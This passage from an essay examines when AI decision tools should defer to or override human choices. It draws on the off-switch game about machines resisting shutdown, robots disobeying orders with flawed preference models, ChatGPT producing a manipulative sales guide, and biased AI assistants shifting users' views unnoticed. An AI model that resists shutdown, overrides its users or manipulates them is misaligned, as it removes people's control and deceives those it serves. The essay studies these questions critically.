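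In *Nudges, Agency, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that nudges preserve people's agency because people can still choose otherwise. He also repeated his point that every choice is made in a setting that influences it. Neither argument addresses McCord's worry about whether people will still be good at choosing.

A better reply is that nobody has time to think carefully about everything. If an engine picks the woman's refrigerator, she has another evening to spend on her business plan. The experiments on chatbots and learning give some support to McCord's concern about lost practice, but they did not test judgement about how to live. His argument is much stronger against handing over every important decision than against getting help choosing a refrigerator.

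McCord also asks who decides what counts as a bias. If a man eats sensibly all day and then has cake at ten in the evening, the engine might classify the cake as a failure of self-control, but it could also be the part of the day he enjoys most. McCord says the engine necessarily decides which it is, and so sets the standard by which it evaluates the man's choices. As he follows its advice, his tastes may change to fit its model of him, and he may feel he is only becoming more rational.

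Sunstein's best answer is that the standard should come from choosers rather than planners. In a talk published by the Cato Institute, he says we should look at what people choose under "epistemically favorable conditions", meaning when they are reasonably free from ignorance and bias. His *Hayekian Behavioral Economics* (2021) proposes five questions to keep whoever applies this test from consulting only their own preferences.

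This works well when something outside the engine can show that a choice was a mistake. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein, 2023) describes how algorithms revealed biases in judges' bail decisions. Researchers can check such decisions by looking at whether released defendants later failed to appear in court.

It works less well when the engine has to classify thirty years of wanting a restaurant as a settled preference or as unrealistic optimism. Looking at what unbiased people choose doesn't help, because we would first have to decide who is unbiased. Robert Sugden (2017) makes a related criticism of Thaler and Sunstein's promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves". He argues that they switch between two meanings of the phrase. The woman's judgement could be the one she makes now, or the one she would make with full information and perfect self-control. McCord's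 "necessarily" is therefore too strong, but his objection is sound for many of the choices people care about most.

His third objection is that the option to refuse gradually loses its value. As an engine performs better, it makes more sense to follow it, but a person who follows it more gets less practice and falls further behind it. Eventually she may be unable to tell whether it still serves her interests, which would make it easy for a dishonest engine to exploit her. McCord expects the damage to be worst among people who never developed a habit of deliberating.

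This could happen, but it is not inevitable. A person who asks an engine for its reasons and sometimes disagrees with it is still practising.

McCord also disagrees with Sunstein about Hayek. He argues that no one can simply collect local knowledge, because much of it comes into existence only when people try things and live with the results. The blog Knowledge Problem (2015) had earlier complained that Sunstein treated knowledge, information and data as more or less the same thing.

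The restaurant illustrates McCord's point. Nobody knows exactly how many people in the woman's town would pay £18 for lunch on a Tuesday until someone tries selling it. An engine can estimate the number from other towns, but if advice from engines dissuades everyone from opening restaurants, there will be fewer towns to estimate from. This is a reason to let some people take risks that look bad on average, though it doesn't show that any particular person would be wise to take one.

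### Who controls the adviser?

Sunstein warns that the designers of choice engines may be trying to get people's time or money rather than help them. An employer's engine could, for instance, enrol staff in high-fee pension plans. To illustrate the danger, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. The response included advice to show customers even more expensive cars first, claim that stock was limited, and quote the monthly payment instead of the full price. It also contained some remarks about ethics, which he notes a seller could easily ignore.

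He proposes that governments update consumer protection law for AI and check all such tools for deception and manipulation. They might also restrict hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than another on the list. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, whom the law requires to put their clients' interests first.

That question matters a great deal because an adviser with a conflict of interest can steer someone without lying. A bank that profits from deposits could build an engine that gives the true failure rate, asks the woman several times whether she is sure, and never mentions the food stall. A landlord's engine could be just as truthful and show her photographs of successful restaurants. Both could leave every option open, and she might find it very hard to notice what they had left out. A duty to put her interests first would at least give her grounds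 for complaint if she found out.

A government engine would not need to make a profit, but Sunstein's proposal covers engines that the law authorises or requires, so officials could influence what the engines recommend. Estlund's question would then apply to those officials. Even if they knew a great deal about restaurants, they would have to explain why that entitles them to steer the user, in terms acceptable to reasonable people who disagree with them about retirement.

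Even well-meaning designers need to find out when they are wrong. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) describes an article he wrote with Cosma Shalizi that objected to nudging mainly for its lack of feedback, not for coercion. Choice engines could have the same problem. If a woman decides against opening a restaurant because of an engine's advice, and the restaurant would have succeeded, she will never know the advice was wrong and so will not complain.

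## When does overriding a person lead to better results than deferring?

Suppose an honest engine advises the 60-year-old woman not to open her restaurant, and she disagrees. If only the outcome for her matters, whoever is more likely to be right should make the decision. Researchers have built simple models of this problem and studied what happens when doctors, judges, managers and pilots can overrule a machine, or when a machine can overrule them.

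### Who is right when they disagree?

A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it should overrule someone, because overruling matters only when the two disagree. Suppose a tool and a person each choose between two options, one of which is better. The tool picks the better one 90 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

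- The tool is right and the person wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of cases.
- The person is right and the tool wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent of cases.

The person and the tool disagree in 26 percent of cases. The tool is right in 69 percent of those (18/26), which is much less impressive than 90 percent.

For every nine disagreements in which the tool is right, there are four in which the person is. If wrongly overruling her and wrongly deferring to her are equally harmful, following the tool gives better results. But if wrongly overruling her does more than 9/4, or 2.25, times as much harm, deferring gives better results.

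The tool's 90 percent accuracy is also an average over many decisions, and a person may know something that makes the current one different. The table shows what happens if that knowledge makes her more accurate, or if the tool is less accurate because its data omit something important.

| Tool is right | Person is right | They disagree | Tool is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 26% | 69% |
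| 90% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 14% | 32% |
| 70% | 80% | 38% | 37% |

If the woman knows that the best cook in town will work for her, and this makes her 95 percent reliable about her own restaurant, the tool will be wrong in about two thirds of their disagreements.

Private knowledge can make a person more reliable than a tool on particular decisions, even when the tool is more accurate overall. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time and people are right 80 percent, the tool must be right in at least two thirds of all disagreements, even if the two never make a mistake on the same case. Always following the tool therefore beats always following the person. Following the person only when she really knows something extra would be better still, but people who wrongly think they have special knowledge can be just as insistent as people who have it.

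### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine serves a person better by leaving her a veto. They wrote about robots that might stop people from switching them off, but the model also fits a bank's computer that could block a payment. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and let her veto it.

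Suppose the computer is considering whether to block the woman's transfer. Compared with letting the money go, a block is worth +10 to her if the restaurant would be bad for her and −10 if it would be good for her. The computer puts the chance that it would be bad at 0.6. If she has a veto, she uses it correctly with chance *r*, whichever is true. The expected values are:

- **Block at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
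- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Leave her a veto:** 0.6 × *r* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *r*) × 10 = 10*r* − 4

A veto is better than an immediate block if 10*r* − 4 is more than 2, that is, if *r* is above 0.6. A woman who always used her veto correctly would get 6. If she accepted every block, she would be right 60 percent of the time and get 2, the same as if she had no veto. If she rejected every block, she would be right 40 percent of the time and get 0, the same as if the computer had done nothing.

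The threshold is 0.6 because that is how likely the computer is to be right. If it were 90 percent sure that the restaurant would be bad for her, her veto would have to be right more than 90 percent of the time. Unequal stakes change the result. If a wrongful block harmed her by 30 instead of 10, blocking at once would be worth 6 − 12 = −6, so letting the money go would be better. Leaving her a veto would be worth 18*r* − 12, which is better than doing nothing if she is right more than two thirds of the time.

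Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine never does worse by leaving a person the choice if she always vetoes what is bad for her and allows what is good. Deferring is strictly better if the machine's plan could turn out either good or bad for her. If the machine is certain what her interests are, it has a reason to defer only if she never makes a mistake.

They also consider people who make mistakes, but less often when more is at stake. Suppose the machine's estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then the gain from leaving a veto, compared with the machine's best alternative, is

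σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow a plan as its value to her rises, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the chance that she reverses the machine's best guess. A veto is therefore most useful when the machine is very unsure and her choices closely follow her interests, and least useful when the machine has a strong, well-founded estimate and she chooses almost at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

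The assumption that people err less when more is at stake is doubtful for some of the choices paternalists worry about. A gambler may be most reckless with his largest bets, and an excited tenant may sign a lease with less care than she takes when buying a coat.

A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion about people who reason imperfectly. The machine will leave them in control only if it is uncertain about what they want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine made as uncertain as possible would be of little use, since it could not tell which plans were worth suggesting.

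### Machines with the wrong idea of what people want

The off-switch game specifies the machine's uncertainty at the start. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a machine that always obeys with one that uses a person's orders to learn what she wants.

If a person never makes mistakes, a machine gets the best results by always obeying her. If she sometimes does, the machine can do better by inferring her underlying preferences and acting on them. In the long run, the improvement over obeying is largest for people who make the most mistakes, but the machine also takes longer to learn their preferences because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

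Suppose a man orders decaf from a coffee machine every evening for a month, then one night presses the button for a double espresso. An obedient machine makes the espresso. One that infers his preferences might conclude that he pressed the wrong button and make decaf. That would usually be right, but he may have a deadline and want to stay awake. A machine that doesn't account for deadlines will treat his order as a mistake.

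Milli and colleagues simulated this problem by leaving some of the features people cared about out of the machine's model. The machine then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful and made the machine more obedient. They also tried a safeguard in which the machine obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them. If the model often failed to, the machine kept obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

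This result is especially relevant to the restaurant. A tool that accounts for income and risk, but not for the woman's thirty-year wish, would classify her plan as a clear mistake. More data about restaurant failures would increase the tool's confidence without correcting its error about her.

Both models measure only how good the result is, so neither gives any value to choosing for oneself. Suppose making the decision herself were worth 2 to the woman. Leaving her a veto would then be worth 10*r* − 2, which would be better than an immediate block whenever *r* was above 0.4. She should then keep the decision even if she would do slightly worse than a coin toss. But the experiments on what people will give up for control don't point to a single figure for that value, and Feinberg would refuse to weigh her right to decide against her own good.

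### A drug alert that doctors could hardly ignore

A trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010 directly tested overriding doctors' decisions. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Hospital computers usually warn doctors who order both, but doctors see so many warnings that they ignore most of them, so the trial used a stronger measure. According to Penn Medicine, the computer blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

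The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians assigned to the block dropped the order after 57 percent of alerts, compared with 13.5 percent under the usual practice. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that giving some patients the usual practice would be unethical.

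Penn Medicine says the delays harmed none of the four patients. However, Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying the block "actually hurt people". He may have counted a delay in urgent treatment as a harm in itself.

The block changed what doctors did. They dropped the order after 111 of its 194 alerts. At the other group's rate they would have dropped about 26, so the block prevented roughly 85 more orders, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those 85 orders would have led to serious bleeding, but the main result counted only orders.

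The trial also illustrates the problem of private knowledge. Strom says that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reasons such as HIV. Their doctors know these reasons, but an alert triggered by the combination alone works the same way for every such order.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

When American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, many receive an algorithm's estimate of the risk that he will miss his court date or commit another crime. They can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

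The judges in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* had information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. They overruled 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Evidently, having this extra information did not ensure that they used it well.

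But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports that the other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overruled it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, the better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people who lived in another state, although an out-of-state address says little about whether someone will misbehave. The study included only 62 judges, so it is weak evidence about what makes a good judge.

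Earlier research had suggested that judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. The judges seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge. In simulations, using an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Even a model trained to copy the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their general rules without their whims.

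The results depend heavily on which algorithm the judges are overruling. In the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases, some judges saw recommendations from a simple points score called the Public Safety Assessment. They followed it about 70 percent of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change how often they made mistakes. A later analysis found that judges in that court would have made more mistakes if they had always had to follow the score, mainly because it was too harsh.

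*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for judges to keep the power to override: the data may contain errors, and a case may be unusual. Both are good reasons, but a judge who overrides in 54 percent of high-risk cases is probably not doing so only because of errors or unusual cases.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers have had similar results. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired after the change stayed about 15 percent longer. Managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, but those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner.

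Managers might care about more than how long people stay, but where Hoffman and colleagues could measure output, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. Most of these managers would probably have got better results by overruling the test less often.

That test was much simpler than today's AI. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to interviews with human recruiters or an AI voice. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. They made 12 percent more job offers after AI interviews, and 17 percent more applicants were still in the job a month later. In this case the AI improved the results by gathering information for the people who made the decisions.

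### Do people and AI do better together?

If people knew when to trust a tool, a person using one would do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

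*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a large difference hidden by the average. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it reject good advice and accept bad advice.

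Those experiments mostly used older systems that sorted things into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. So the problem has persisted as AI has improved. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

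People sometimes accept advice they should reject, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This matters for the off-switch game, because a person's power to veto the machine has no effect if they accept whatever it proposes.

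Judges, by contrast, seem to rely on algorithms too little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely on them too much, and in Virginia the influence of one sentencing tool faded over time. Judges are used to exercising authority and can easily ignore a score, whereas someone labelling hundreds of items for a small payment has little reason to dispute an algorithm's suggestions. We therefore can't assume that a person with a veto will use it too rarely, or too often, without considering who she is and how hard it is for her to use it.

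### Diagnosis

Doctors have so far gained little from AI that diagnoses better than they do. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

By 2026 the gap was larger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of a system that can ask questions, order tests and revise its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it was right in 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases. Doctors were right in 36 percent when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors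 47 percent.

The arithmetic of disagreement also applies to these figures, except that the doctor and the system can disagree and both be wrong, because there are many possible diagnoses. If their errors were independent, then when exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about 90 percent of the time in the difficult cases and about 82 percent of the time in the emergency cases. A doctor who overruled this system without a specific reason would usually be making a mistake.

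The study used simulated cases, compared the system with individual doctors rather than teams of specialists, and did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at a hospital in Boston. In a real hospital, a doctor can examine the patient, so she may have private knowledge that she lacked in the simulation.

A diagnosis also doesn't settle what the patient should do. Even with a perfect forecast, the woman who refused dialysis would still have had to decide whether the life she expected was worth the treatment.

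### Aircraft that overrule their pilots

Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus airliners have had computers that limit what a pilot can do. In normal operation, they prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling the aircraft, or manoeuvring hard enough to overload it. Boeing's comparable airliners resist such manoeuvres, but a pilot can still make them by pushing harder on the controls.

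If a pilot suddenly has to avoid a mountain, an Airbus lets her pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall. But in 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled out of a dive at about 5 g, twice the limit an Airbus computer would allow, and landed safely. Limits might have prevented that dive, though, because it began when the crew let the aircraft roll too far. Both companies' aircraft are very safe and differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from their accident records which approach is better.

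Limits can also leave people badly prepared for when those limits disappear. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft from a stall. One pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

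Boeing's MCAS is a clear case of a harmful override. This software on the 737 MAX relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018, a faulty sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight. The pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but the software kept pushing it down until the aircraft crashed. That crash and a similar one in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors, push only once each time it detected a problem, and never push harder than a pilot could pull back.

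The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16 fighters has a much better record. It predicts the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb, and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began installing the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had passed out during hard turns.

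The off-switch game helps explain the difference. The F-16 system waits until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, so a pilot who has not reacted is probably unconscious or has lost track of the ground. He is very unlikely to choose correctly in the next second, and he almost certainly does not want to crash. MCAS relied on a broken sensor and intervened against pilots who were awake, could see that the nose was pointing down and were trying to raise it. Those pilots had private knowledge that the software lacked.

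### From professional decisions to personal ones

In all these cases, people broadly agree on what a good result is. A pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, and a doctor wants the correct diagnosis. Personal decisions are often different. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, writing about judges, call this difficulty the problem of omitted payoffs. If a judge gives a low-risk defendant a long sentence, he may have predicted badly, or he may have predicted well and wanted to punish a serious crime. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law required the judges in their study to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The woman is under no such restriction and can consider more than her risk of losing money.

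It is also hard to know what would have happened to the people who were stopped. Researchers can see what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done. Researchers in the bail studies partly solved this problem because courts assign cases at random to strict and lenient judges. Customers are not randomly assigned to banks, so a bank would have only a rough idea of how the restaurants it blocked would have done.

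The models also require an estimate of how often a person chooses correctly. Judges make hundreds of similar decisions, so researchers can identify which judges overrule an algorithm well. But the woman will open only one restaurant. Her past choices of cars and holidays are little evidence of whether she is right this time, and the average for other 60-year-olds may be misleading for someone with her experience and savings.

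Professionals also decide mostly for other people. Judges required to follow an algorithm would lose some discretion at work, but they would still run their own lives. A defendant who might go to jail has a strong claim to the more accurate decision, whoever makes it. Nobody has a similar claim on the woman's choice about her own savings. The models leave out the value of making a decision oneself, which is small for a judge setting a stranger's bail but may be very large for the woman.

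The professional evidence applies best to personal decisions that resemble professional ones. If a man is about to take a second dose of a heart drug because he has forgotten the first, whether he is in danger is a question of fact, and he almost certainly wants to avoid the danger. The same is true of a woman about to send her savings to a fraudster because she thinks he works for her bank. In both cases, someone else can be much more likely to be right, and the person would probably agree once they knew the facts.

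## How should a decision-support tool treat a choice it judges bad?

When a man comes back for a second dose of his heart drug and his automatic pill dispenser stays shut, it overrides his choice, and he will probably be grateful. Few conflicts between a user's choice and a tool's recommendation are that simple. A tool can also do many things short of stopping its user, and some of them burden the user very little.

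### From informing to blocking

The table lists nine responses, roughly from mildest to most severe. The user is the 60-year-old woman who wants to put most of her savings into a restaurant with an 80 percent chance of failing.

| Response | What it costs her autonomy | Who would permit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inform:** show her the 80 percent figure | Almost nothing, if the figure is true | Nearly everyone |
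| **Warn:** tell her she could lose the money | Some attention, and more if the warning is exaggerated or keeps coming back | Mill, who let people reason and plead with each other |
| **Recommend:** suggest a food stall instead | Practice in judging for herself, if she gets used to following advice | Mill, though McCord worries about the habit |
| **Set a default:** hold the transfer for a week unless she clicks to send it now | One click, and some influence that she may not notice | Thaler and Sunstein |
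| **Delay:** hold it for a week whatever she clicks | Time, and perhaps the lease | Feinberg, if her choice may not be voluntary; Gerald Dworkin, as insurance against lapses |
| **Ask for reasons:** make her explain the plan first | Privacy, and the indignity of explaining herself | Feinberg, if she only has to show that she understands |
| **Require a second person:** make someone else confirm it | Sole control of her money | Feinberg, if that person checks only for pressure or confusion |
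| **Block with appeal:** refuse, but let her contest it | The decision, until she wins it back | Feinberg, given strong evidence that her choice is not voluntary; Conly, if a block serves her own ends |
| **Block outright** | The decision | Conly, on the same condition; Mill, only to protect other people |

The order is only approximate. If the landlord will rent the premises to someone else on Friday, a week's delay would end the woman's plan, and she would much rather answer a few questions than wait.

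A tool that asks for reasons is checking that she understands the risk if it releases the money once she has repeated the figure correctly and said what she would live on, but it is blocking her if it grades her reasons and rejects weak ones. Similarly, a second person could be a friend who only confirms that nobody is threatening her, or a brother who can stop her because he doesn't approve of restaurants.

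The tool should not deceive the user, even though deception leaves every option open to her. A lie about the failure rate would damage her cognitive autonomy more than a week's delay that she knows about.

A chatbot that declines to write her business plan has not overridden her, because she can still write it herself or use another chatbot. The difference between declining and overriding would matter much less if every chatbot refused.

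### What should move a case up or down?

*Harm to other people* can justify blocking a choice outright, and doing so isn't paternalistic. If some of the savings belong to the woman's brother, the bank can refuse to transfer his share without judging whether the restaurant is a good idea.

Irreversibility is a reason for caution, but it can apply to the tool's intervention as well as to the user's choice. If a 60-year-old wants to put her savings into a business, lost savings would be hard to replace, but so would the lease on the only suitable premises in town if the tool stopped her from signing it. Designers should consider both risks. This usually favours a short delay over a block, because after a delay she can still go ahead or back out.

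If it is doubtful that a user is choosing voluntarily, the tool is justified in checking, but that justification ends once she passes the check. The danger is that designers will count disagreement with the tool as a sign of confusion, which would make it impossible for anyone who disagrees to pass.

Reliability has to mean how often the tool is right when it and the user disagree. That rate can be much lower than its overall accuracy. A more reliable tool can reasonably give firmer warnings, but its accuracy alone doesn't give anyone the right to use it to block the user's choice.

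For competent adults, the most important factor is probably whether the tool and the user disagree about facts or values. A simple test is to ask what would change the user's mind. If the woman would drop the plan on learning the failure rate, the tool only has to tell her the rate. If she already knows it and still prefers a risky restaurant to a safe retirement, the tool has no factual error to correct.

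The factors can conflict. An experienced climber who sets out alone on a dangerous mountain may die, which is irreversible, but he knows and accepts the risk. Feinberg would let him go once it was clear that he understood the risk. Conly could justify stopping him only if the climb defeated his own long-term aims, and climbing may be one of those aims.

### The restaurant

If the woman enters the transfer in her bank's app, the app could ask how likely she thinks the restaurant is to fail. If she types 20 percent, she may have confused the forecast's chances of success and failure, so the app would show her the correct figure and ask whether she still wants to go ahead.

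Suppose she types 80. The app warns her that the sum is most of her savings, suggests trying a food stall for a summer, and holds the money for a week by default. If she presses the button to send it at once, the app should send it, because she has shown that she knows the main fact and the remaining disagreement is about how she wants to live.

A few changes in the story would justify stronger intervention. If the landlord is on the phone telling her what to type, the app should impose a delay that she cannot skip, and a trained member of staff should call her. If she says she signed the lease this afternoon against her own better judgement, a few days' wait would help her do what she had resolved to do. But if she only wants to make her former colleagues jealous, her motive doesn't justify stopping her. The app could ask whether a season of their envy is worth giving up twenty years of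 comfort, and it should let her go ahead if she says yes.

### A suicidal user

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has lost her job and intends to kill herself. Her choice would be irreversible, and despair, drink or illness may well be distorting it. Suicidal crises also often pass, and roughly nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Delay is therefore more valuable here than in almost any other case, and even Feinberg's soft paternalism supports it.

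Just informing the user is harmless in the restaurant case but can be dangerous here. A chatbot should refuse to describe methods, ask whether she is in immediate danger, give her a crisis line number and encourage her to contact someone she trusts. It should also keep talking to her, since only refusing could leave her alone with the problem.

A chatbot cannot physically restrain a user whose life may be in danger, so its strongest option is to bring in another person. It should first ask for her consent. Alerting someone without her consent could save her life, but it exposes a private conversation, and a false alarm could send police to the home of someone who was only describing how she felt last year. People who expect this may stop telling chatbots the truth. Such alerts seem justified only when the danger appears immediate and the user will not contact anyone herself, and the company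 should tell all users in advance that it may send them.

Some wishes to die may be fully voluntary, such as that of a terminally ill man in a country that permits assisted dying. Feinberg would respect his choice. But a chatbot cannot establish from a conversation that a choice is voluntary, and such countries generally require doctors to assess the patient. The chatbot can explain the law to him and discuss his fears without helping him to die.

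### Authorising the override in advance

A tool has a much better justification for blocking a person's choice if that person asked it to. Philosophers and doctors call this a Ulysses contract.

Gambling self-exclusion is a common example. In Great Britain, people can register with GAMSTOP, which bars them from every licensed gambling website for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. An outright block is normally the most severe response, but here the gambler chose it in advance.

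Some people want similar arrangements for mental illness. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that doctors should admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving her money away, even if she objects at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments on this idea from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, 82 percent of whom supported it. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents chose to answer a survey and add a comment, so others with the diagnosis may be less keen.

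It is hard to decide whether the website should obey the gambler's earlier wish or his present one. His wish to be let in also counts, and he might say that he was too timid when he made the contract. The contract doesn't settle the question just by coming first, because we don't usually let people's old opinions govern them for the rest of their lives.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a hard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her. He has changed his mind, perhaps for the rest of his life, whereas the gambler is acting on a craving.

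The earlier self has the strongest claim when the person foresaw a particular temporary state and, once out of it, still wants the arrangement. This is true of many gamblers and people with bipolar disorder, but not of the nobleman. A tool cannot always distinguish a temporary craving from a lasting change of mind, but a waiting period can help. If the woman told her bank last year to refuse any large payment for a restaurant, the bank could let her cancel the instruction with two weeks' notice, so that she could not undo it in one excited afternoon.

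This method wouldn't help the young nobleman, who wanted to block a settled decision. A bank is probably right not to offer what he wanted, since it would have to overrule its current customer to enforce the wishes of someone who, for practical purposes, no longer exists.

The authorisation must also be genuine. A bank that profits from deposits could put a self-binding clause on page 40 of its terms and later claim the customer had asked for it.

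### Designs that keep the user thinking

Most tools only advise, but their design still affects whether the final decision is really the user's. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez argue in *Autonomy by Design* (2025) that AI advice can damage both parts of autonomy, competence and authenticity. It damages competence partly because AI systems give little sign of when they are failing. People can see that a shovel is broken, and radiologists can see when a patient has moved during a scan, but a wrong AI prediction usually looks the same as a right one.

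The damage to authenticity is harder to notice. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. The writers' own opinions moved in the direction of the bias. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30 percent when it didn't. People cannot decide whether to endorse a change in their values if they do not know it has happened.

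They recommend several design patterns:

- **Warn users when the tool may be wrong.** Software can detect that a case is unlike the data the tool learned from. The restaurant tool might say that its data include very few owners whose pensions cover their rent.
- **Give the person and the tool separate jobs.** People are bad at supervising a machine that does the same task as they do. In one study, consultants' problem-solving was 23 percent worse when AI wrote the first draft of their reports. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and screening improved.
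- **Make people practise without the tool.** Pilots and doctors already have to refresh their skills regularly.
- **Add friction that prompts reflection.** A tool can interrupt the user at a point where she should think about what she values.
- **Adapt the tool to the user's values,** so that she does not gradually adapt to the tool's.

The separate-jobs pattern suits the restaurant decision well. The tool can estimate failure rates while the woman writes down what she wants from the next twenty years, before she sees any recommendation. The last pattern is riskier because a tool that adapts too readily to an optimistic person's outlook may stop giving her information she doesn't want to hear.

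Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence yet for failure warnings or reflective friction. They also describe how an institution can make a right to disagree almost worthless. NarxCare, an American system, predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It can count painkillers bought for a pet, a mistake a doctor could easily clear up by asking. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers, and could lose their licences or face prosecution. Because of these risks, the system works much like a block for a worried doctor, even though it only makes recommendations.

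Researchers have tested friction more than the other patterns. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, made people less likely to accept bad advice than simply showing the advice with an explanation.

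Adding friction did not eliminate the problem, and people liked the most effective designs least. It mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may be least useful to those who rely on tools most.

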